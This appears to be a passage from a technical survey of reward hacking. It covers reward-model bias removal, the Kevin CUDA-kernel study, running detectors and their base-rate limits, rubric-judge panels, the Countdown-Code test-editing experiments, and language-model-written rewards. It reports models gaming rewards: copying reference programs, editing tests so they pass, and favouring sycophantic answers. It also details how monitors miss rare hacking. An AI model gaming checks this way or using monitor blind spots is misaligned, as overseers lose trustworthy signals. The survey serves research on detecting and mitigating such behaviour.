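| Agreement with the user | Models favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases, on questions they could answer | No reduction without a cost |
| Style of particular language models | Correlations with the reward of up to 0.4 | Not removed |

The length result suggests that earlier fixes can overcorrect. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these models then preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Agreement was hard to remove because it is often right to agree with a user. Removing the agreement direction made the models less likely to favour a user's suggestions, whether wrong or correct.

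Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the top five models on the benchmark. They also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems. The edits almost eliminated the length bias, cutting the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

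The right amount to remove also varied between models. One test measured whether the reward model preferred confident wording on correct answers and cautious wording on wrong ones. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights w instead of the features. For a linear last layer, the two are equivalent, because w · (h − (p · h)p) equals (w − (p · w)p) · h. In the two-feature example, w becomes (0, 1) and the scores are again 3 and 2. The main difference is that HARVE chooses the directions using only pairs on which the reward model preferred the bad answer. It also removes several directions at once.

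HARVE also subtracts more than the full amount. For one model, Liu and colleagues multiply the subtraction by 2.5, so the model penalises the unwanted features 1.5 times as strongly as it rewarded them before.

Their test set contains 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. In most of them, the good answer is a legal or compliance text written or revised by lawyers, and the flawed one has the same length and structure but contains a specific fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For each of eight reward models, they targeted the three or four kinds of fault on which the model did worst. Averaged over the models, the share of targeted pairs on which the reward model preferred the good answer rose from 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached only about 70%. (These averages come from the results for each model; the paper's own summary gives a slightly smaller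 gain.)

The edited models still preferred the flawed answer in about one in seven targeted pairs. On the other kinds of fault, the average hardly changed, and three of the eight models got slightly worse. One small model still preferred the flawed answer in 45% of the pairs where that answer was off-topic.

HARVE improved results on flattering or overly agreeable answers, and a difference in test cases explains the apparent contradiction with what Fein and colleagues found. The agreeable answer is always the flawed one in HARVE's pairs, so a model that simply marked down agreement would do well. The test by Fein and colleagues included cases where the user was right, which revealed the drawback of marking down agreement.

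Neither study trained a policy on the edited reward models, so we don't know how long the improvements would last under optimisation. Both methods also require the designer to know the bias in advance, so they would not have helped with the habit of answering in lists, described earlier, until someone had noticed it in a trained policy.

### Sparsity and loopholes in Kevin

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into several of the problems with gates while training a language model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Each task supplies a reference program written with the software library PyTorch, and the model has to write a faster equivalent. The score is

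S = 0.3c + c × (time of reference program / time of kernel)

where c is 1 if the kernel gives the same results as the reference program on random inputs, and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel that runs at half the reference speed scores 0.8, and one at twice the speed scores 2.3. A potentially faster kernel with one syntax error scores 0.

When the model had one attempt per task, its reward stopped improving after about 50 training steps. Many of its kernels needed only a small fix, but they scored 0, so training discouraged them. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding intermediate steps, such as writing a kernel that compiles. The model then wrote kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct, much as the agent in the corridor collected its bonus without reaching the goal.

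They addressed this by letting the model revise each kernel over several attempts, with feedback on what went wrong. The reward for an attempt is its own score plus the scores of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.4 for each step. If three attempts score 0, 0.8 and 2.3, the first earns 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.688. Only correct kernels still get a score of their own, but a broken kernel can now earn credit from a later one that works. It gets this credit even if the later kernel didn't build on it, so the signal is noisy.

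On 100 test tasks, with 16 series of eight attempts each, the original model solved 56%. Training with single attempts and training with repeated attempts each raised this to 82%, but repeated attempts produced faster kernels. The best kernels averaged 1.10 times the reference speed after training with repeated attempts, compared with 0.85 times after training with single attempts.

The gate also had a loophole because it checked only a kernel's results, not how the kernel produced them. In early experiments, a smaller model often copied the reference program or called it from inside its own code. This gave correct results, and a kernel that matched the reference speed would score 1.3.

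GRPO made this worse. Suppose 15 of 16 responses score 0 and one copied program scores 1.3. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the copy has an advantage of about 3.9. It would have the same advantage with a score of 0.1, so reducing the reward for copying would not have helped unless it was reduced to 0.

Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that could write enough correct kernels to earn reward without copying. It still took a partial shortcut on tasks that combine several operations, rewriting the simple ones and leaving the computationally demanding one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. This rule blocks the shortcuts they had seen, but someone had to find those shortcuts in the model's output before anyone could write the rule.

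## Automatic checks while training runs

A running check automates part of the search for reward hacking. At intervals during training, a program compares two things that should agree and reacts when they diverge.

| What the check compares | Warning sign | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training score and held-out score | The training score rises while the other stalls or falls | A second judge or test that training never uses |
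| Score of an output and scores of altered copies | The score drops when only the layout changes | A program that alters one aspect at a time |
| Current policy and trusted policy | The two act differently in the same situation | A policy that someone has already examined |

The program can then alert a person, stop the run, penalise the suspicious output or drop it from the training data. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes someone look at a few outputs, but if it triggers a penalty, the policy learns to avoid something harmless.

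*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check of the first kind for rubric-based training, in which a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a set of prompts unlike those it trains on. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. The check tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, and the training reward.

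The gap alone could hide errors that cancel out. If the training judge wrongly credits two criteria and wrongly rejects two others, the gap is zero, but two criteria still count as overclaimed. The training reward is included to test safeguards, because a safeguard that merely slowed all learning would also narrow the gap, and the slowdown would show in the training reward.

### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

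Pan and colleagues turned the third comparison into a benchmark in 2022. A detector is given a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable but not outstanding, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. The unknown policies came from the group's traffic and pandemic simulations. One of the researchers used the true reward to label each one, leaving out unclear cases.

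The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. On the highway ramp, for example, a trusted policy that merges would accelerate where the hacking policy keeps its car still. The detectors measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance, both standard distances between probability distributions. The anomaly score is either the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

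The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging road, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging road, speed counted only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
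| Merging road, speed in place of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic, political cost missing | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range did best on the tasks where the means did worst, but a designer would need the true rewards to know which detector to use. The samples are also tiny. The first row has only 21 pairs to compare, so 81.0% means that 17 were correct.

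Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real problems that raise an alarm). These scores make the detectors look better than they are. On the first task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

Like a penalty for leaving a reference policy, these detectors also react to good changes, such as a better way to drive.

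### Evaluator stress tests

The second comparison doesn't need a trusted policy. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alter an output and measure how its score changes. For a language model, they make five copies that change only the format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and five that reword the content but keep the format. Let Δ_format and Δ_content be the average drops in the judge's score. The test computes

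G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of G above 0.6 counts as gaming. In simulated environments, the test instead changes features such as the physics settings, since an agent whose high score depends on a simulator bug should lose it when those settings change slightly.

One legitimate summary got 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Changing its format lowered its score by 0.08 and changing its content lowered it by 0.15, so G is 0.35. Another summary, full of bullet points and repetition, got 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Changing its format lowered its score by 0.31, while rewording it raised the score by 0.12.

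In the second case, G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6, although it should lie between 0 and 1. The test still flags the summary, but if the format had been worth only 0.10, the denominator would have been negative, G would have been −5, and the test would have missed it. A program using the formula therefore needs a rule for negative drops.

G is also unreliable when both drops are small. Separate models check that both kinds of copy keep the original's meaning, so a judge that responded only to meaning would hardly react to either kind, and G would be a ratio of two small random numbers. For example, drops of 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.67, which is over the threshold. Requiring a minimum effect of format before flagging anything would help.

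The published precision and recall need some care:

| Setting | Labelled cases | Share that were hacking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, robots and grid worlds | 2,156 | 21.3% | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, headline figures | 1,200 | 17.1% | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Language models, figures in the ablation | 1,200 | 17.1% | 71.7% | 75.2% |

The headline figures for language models are the same as the results for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the main breakdown. They can't also be the average of all eight, so the lower figures are more believable.

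The figures in the first row come from six other detectors, not the stress test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for those detectors, none of which perturbs anything. The two that contribute most compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so they work only where a program can compute the true reward.

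For language models, the stress test is one of three detectors. The second tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores, and the third looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested whether the three detectors catch different failures. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Type of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracker | All three detectors |
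|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| Confident false statements | 14.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Invented citations | 18.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

A false statement remains false in any format, so the stress test has little to detect. The correlation tracker catches much of what the stress test misses, but it depends on human scores. Akter and colleagues say monitoring needs human labels only for calibration and occasional audits, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that measures agreement with people.

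In one run with GPT-4 as judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, the median alarm came three checkpoints before the rate at which people preferred the trained model's answers fell below half.

The researchers examined 50 false alarms in the simulated environments and found that 42% concerned useful exploration. One simulated robot set off a detector by trying to run backwards, which eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. The detectors also missed a recommender that drifted slowly towards clickbait. Its divergence from the true objective reached 0.24, below the threshold of 0.30.

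### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

About a fifth of the labelled cases in these tests were hacking. The share could be far smaller in a real run, which would make precision far worse even if the detector worked just as well.

The detectors have a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, and 21.3% of episodes are hacked, so they wrongly flag about 6.1% of the honest episodes. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 10,000 episodes.

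| Hacked episodes | Hacked and flagged | Honest and flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,130 | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 100 | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 10 | 8 | 608 | 1% |

If one episode in a hundred is hacked, someone checking the alarms would review roughly seven unhacked episodes for every hacked one. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.8% of unhacked episodes.

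Akter and colleagues partly avoid this problem by intervening only when more than 10% of the outputs in a sample are flagged, instead of reacting to single outputs. For language models the false-alarm rate is about 6%, so a policy that isn't hacking usually stays below the limit. With 100 outputs in the sample, chance would still trigger an intervention at between 4 and 5% of clean checkpoints. Hacking has to reach about 5.5% of outputs before the expected share of flagged outputs passes 10%, so a policy that did something seriously wrong once in a thousand answers would go unnoticed.

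In tests, three interventions together raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers from 52.1% to 60.4%: lowering the scores of format-heavy outputs, switching judges at random and filtering out flagged samples. The same extra computing without the detectors gave 54.2%. Leaving out the filtering made almost no difference (60.0%).

### A panel of judges for rubric rewards

A rubric gives a running check more information than a single score, because a program can compare judgements on each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate two problems. The verifier, which is the language model that applies the rubric during training, may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

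One study trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, graded the answers with the same rubrics. These judges may still share errors, as ensemble members do.

The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the verifier credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. It is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject. If the verifier newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

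| Subject | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without the policy exploiting the verifier, because an inconsistent verifier credits some criteria at one checkpoint that it didn't credit at the one before. As real improvement slows, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new ones. The rewards are better evidence of exploitation. Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still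 improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not its dose. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the split between the three causes was almost the same. A designer could therefore improve many rubrics by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

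Running three judges at every checkpoint may cost too much, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses only the policy. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, then computes how probable each answer would be without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy already tends to write the same answers without the rubric as with it.

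In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak verifier, the gap levelled off or reversed in mid-training, while the training reward showed no sign that training should stop. But four runs is a small sample, and two curves that both rise and flatten will correlate highly almost regardless of what they measure. The agreement on when to stop is more useful, although it holds only to within 100 steps, or four checkpoints.

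The panel can't detect a flaw in the rubric while it grades with that rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had judges compare answers without one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that these judges preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, even when the model had been trained with the strong verifier. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model. As with the robot that reaches the dock without its parcel, the reward missed part of the goal, because the trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

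### Planting a bias to learn when hacking starts

Nobody normally knows the step at which a policy began to hack, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came early or late. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by deliberately planting a flaw in the reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise and a fixed format. The program logs the two parts of the reward separately, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus.

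They track two smoothed measures, the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. They set the start of hacking at the first step where both measures pass their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on each feature with two datasets. It hacked the reward in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. To explain these differences, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

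| Dataset | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bonus sooner if the feature was already correlated with good answers. That makes sense, because training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers even before the bonus has an effect. But there are only six data points, and the 60-step window ends just before the earliest case began.

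Finding no problems in the first hundred steps is thus weak evidence that a reward is safe. Checks also need to be frequent, because in five of the six cases the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start. The exception was the fixed format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when told to.

The choice of held-out test matters too. Training on health questions without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5, so a designer using only Arena-Hard would have preferred the hacked model.

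Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs (the step, prompt, answer and score) and looks for the start of hacking without seeing the two rewards separately. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the agent flagged all six hacked runs. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the agent would flag clean runs, and the base-rate problem applies here too.

### Inferring the reward that training instilled

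An auditor may have a trained model but no training logs and no access to the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from the change in the model's behaviour. If training maximised a reward with a KL penalty of weight β, and did so perfectly, the reward for a response would be

β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

plus a constant for each prompt. With β at 0.1, a response that became 20 times as likely must have earned about 0.3 more than one whose probability stayed the same.

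IR³ infers the reward without computing these probabilities directly. It trains a network to pick out the trained model's response to each prompt from a set that also includes several responses from the original model, and uses the network's score as the inferred reward. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits that score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active for any one response.

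Beigi and colleagues use a small set of known hacked responses to find the features behind hacking. They flag a feature if it raises the score on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, they would flag a feature that usually adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, if it added an average of 0.7 on the hacked responses.

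They tested this on three known types of hacking: overoptimisation of a proxy, long-windedness and needless refusals. The inferred rewards correlated with the actual ones at 0.89 or higher. The chance of ranking a hacked response above a clean one was 86% to 91%, compared with 58% to 79% for the proxy score alone. Removing or penalising the flagged features in further training reduced hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

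The method needs only responses from before and after training, so a designer could also apply it to saved checkpoints during a run. But different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and Beigi and colleagues claim only that their reward accounts for the change. IR³ also needs known hacked examples, a more practical limit that it shares with the methods for editing known biases out of a reward model.

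### Penalising hacks or filtering the data

Once a check has found hacking, the designer can penalise it in the current run or remove its source and train again. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in a setting where the true reward is exact. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic is right for the original numbers, so any case with a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack.

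The models first learned from about 15,600 examples written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. That was enough to affect Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone but hacked in over 96% of cases when it trained on these examples first. Llama3.1-8B, however, hardly hacked at all.

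They then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheating examples, then train as before | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |
| Penalise each detected hack | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Forbid test changes in the prompt, milder wording | Below 20% | Near 0.4 |
| Forbid test changes in the prompt, stricter wording | Below 20% | Fell to zero |

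A fifth remedy, instructing the model to cheat during training and dropping that instruction afterwards, also kept hacking below 20%, but true reward fell early and only partly recovered. Under a check that tracked only hacking, the strict prompt would have looked like a success, even though the model had stopped solving problems.

The penalties were oddly mild, since a detected hack still earned 1 − p, with p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, while an honest failure earned 0. Even at the largest penalty, an honest attempt earned more on average than a detected hack only if its chance of success was above 25%. When every other answer to a problem fails, GRPO also reinforces a lone hack just as strongly at a reward of 0.25 as at 1, as with the copied kernel programs. Larger penalties worked better, and they also reduced hacking on other coding problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the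 share that were hacks fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

Khalifa and colleagues argue that the penalty is easier to implement than training on the true reward because it needs only a program that detects changes to the files. But every hack in this environment involves such a change, so a designer could use the same program to give hacks a reward of 0, which would amount to training on the true reward.

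Few detectors are that reliable outside a test environment. Wong, Engels and Nanda (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it works as a penalty during training.

Filtering avoids that difficulty because it happens once, before reinforcement learning begins, and the policy being trained can't affect it. It requires a way to recognise correct solutions in the examples, and it has to be thorough, since fewer than 200 cheating examples were enough to teach hacking here. Models can also learn to hack during reinforcement learning itself, which filtering doesn't prevent. Of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning without seeing any of these examples, two learned to hack. For models like those, the designer would still need a penalty or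 a test that the model can't edit.

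## Reward functions written and revised by language models

People wrote most of the shaping terms described so far. Language models can also write them as program code, producing dozens of versions in the time a person needs to write one. The designer then has to find out which versions lead to the intended behaviour.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, also called Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which appeared in October 2026, compares Eureka with its successors and describes the loop they share:

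1. A language model reads a description of the task and usually the environment's source code, and writes one or more candidate rewards.
2. A verification step checks the candidates, at least for programming errors.
3. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that passes.
4. The method scores the trained policies.
5. It keeps the best candidate or candidates, and the language model revises them using feedback from training.

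In one run of Eureka, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, which all passed verification. After a million training steps on each reward, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how the values of that reward's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

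Verification confirmed only that the code defined a reward function, ran for one step and returned finite numbers. It didn't test whether the reward had anything to do with pressing a button. Three methods make that connection in different ways:

| Method | What ties the written reward to the task | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The trained policy's score on the original reward | A program that computes the original reward |
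| CARD | A test that successful trajectories earn more than failed ones | Stored trajectories, labelled as successes or failures |
| RDA | A vision-language model's rating of the trained policy | Video and a written instruction |

### Eureka: selection by the original reward

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues treat the original reward as a score that the designer can compute for a trained policy but may not be able to train on directly. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, and Eureka keeps the one whose policy scores highest. GPT-4 also receives feedback on each part of the reward. Leaving out this feedback lowered the average normalised score on the nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator by 28.6%.

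Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues trained new policies on each final reward, so the gain didn't come just from a lucky training run. But Eureka ran five searches of 80 candidates for each task and selected rewards by the same score used in the comparison, while the human-written rewards had no similar search.

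Selection by score checks the policy that training happened to produce, which is a weaker test than checking the reward itself. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for entering state 2, an agent that had learned to walk to the goal but hadn't yet found the loop would get a perfect original score, so Eureka could keep this reward. Longer training could then lead to the loop. A designer who changes the training algorithm or its settings after the search should therefore check the original score again.

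The search also doesn't make the written reward more like the original. The October 2026 comparison measured this with EPIC, the distance that ignores harmless shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards written by Eureka, CARD and RDA were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own dense reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The distance rose slightly over five rounds and was almost uncorrelated with how well the policies did. It was measured only in situations that a competent policy visits.

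### CARD: a test before training

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, try to reject bad candidates before training. Their method, CARD, trains a policy on its first reward and stores the successful and failed trajectories. It then uses each revised reward to score the stored trajectories. In the strict form of the test, every success must score higher than every failure. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if at least 80% of the comparisons are correct. If a reward fails, CARD skips training and shows the language model where the order was wrong.

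This resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, but with success or failure in place of an expert's ranking. Unlike the coefficient, CARD divides each trajectory's discounted return by its number of steps. Success often ends an episode early, so without this division a long failure could collect more reward by lasting longer.

That correction can hide the fault the designer needs to find. In the corridor with the bad bonus, walking to the goal earns 0.836 over five steps, or 0.167 per step. Looping for 50 steps earns 0.942, or 0.019 per step. The reward passes CARD's test easily, although looping has the higher total return, which the agent is trained to maximise. Comparing total returns as well would have exposed the loop, provided the stored failures included one.

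Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Most of that reduction comes from asking the language model for three rewards instead of 96, a change that doesn't depend on the test.

The October 2026 experiments used a similar test, which required each candidate to give an expert policy more reward than a random one. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Claude Opus 5 wrote them, and it is much more capable than the GPT-4 version used with CARD. Current models may rarely write rewards bad enough to fail such an easy test.

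### RDA: a vision model's rating

A success score does not always measure how the robot succeeds. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package to the target, which counted as a success.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the success score with ratings from GPT-5. The method, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. GPT-5 uses videos of each trained policy to rate every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each rating. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average rating, then revises both the reward and the list of subtasks.

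In one round of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box with its torso. GPT-5 rated the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and noted the weak contact. The revised reward multiplied the term for moving the box forward by a measure of contact that required both hands, so moving the box without them brought no reward. The gates used to combine verifiers and learned scores work the same way.

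| Reward | Alignment, tabletop tasks | Success, tabletop tasks | Alignment, humanoid tasks | Success, humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people (dense) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Alignment here measures how closely the behaviour in the videos matches the instruction. RDA's advantage is largest on the four humanoid tasks, which are longer and offer more ways to succeed with poorly aligned behaviour. In a test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so the video analysis probably accounts for most of RDA's advantage.

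However, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment figures from videos. RDA had searched for rewards that a similar model rated highly, while Eureka had searched for rewards that produced a high success rate. If the two models make the same errors, the comparison can't reveal them, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings as a check.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Each of these papers tested its own method with its own models and settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a shared benchmark, BIRD, which represents 14 published methods as settings of one program. The paper compares six of these methods on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

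REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates and combines them, did best in three of the four sets of tasks. RDA did best in the fourth, HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but not by as much as its far smaller training budget would suggest. Later rounds added less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights on existing terms. (The constrained methods described earlier can learn such weights during a single training run.)

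The researchers also switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under the candidate reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

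With 30 comparisons, chance alone could produce about one apparent improvement, so one of the four may not be real. Ranking by task success ties the search most directly to the original reward.

The researchers then combined simple choices into two new methods that differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S, which uses the benchmark's own reward, came first overall, and ERA-U, which uses a vision model's ratings, came second. ERA-U doesn't use the benchmark score during a search, but the researchers chose its settings based on task success on four of the tasks. The order of the methods stayed the same when they left those tasks out.

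### When people watched the policies

Two of the paper's authors then watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the policy completed the task and, except on the MuJoCo tasks, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
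|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. In Assistax, the raters' scores were higher than the benchmark's because the arm looked well placed and the camera often couldn't show whether the tool touched the patient, so the human ratings are the doubtful measure. In HumanoidBench, the benchmark's scores were higher than the raters' because its reward function gives credit for upright, forward movement that the raters didn't regard as walking, so the reward is more likely to be the problem.

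Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, so a policy can score well without walking or crawling as a person would. The raters also gave almost every HumanoidBench policy the lowest mark for naturalness, including those with low scores, so this doesn't show that higher scores made the movement worse.

To test whether the nine policies were oddities of reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies, so the problem is in the benchmark's reward.

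The most worrying case was an Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, which includes terms for contact force, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. However, it scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences.

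The study is small, and its raters knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The hand-written policies and the force measurement are stronger evidence because neither depends on subjective judgment.

### A flawed original reward

A check against the original reward can't find faults in that reward. On HumanoidBench, Eureka and the other methods that used the benchmark's reward had no basis for rejecting a policy that earned a high score by rocking. A wider search may make the problem worse by giving the method more chances to find a candidate that exploits the fault. Ma and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their task score might not match what people want. When they used written human feedback to revise the reward for a running humanoid, most of the 20 participants preferred the new policy, although it ran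 a little slower.

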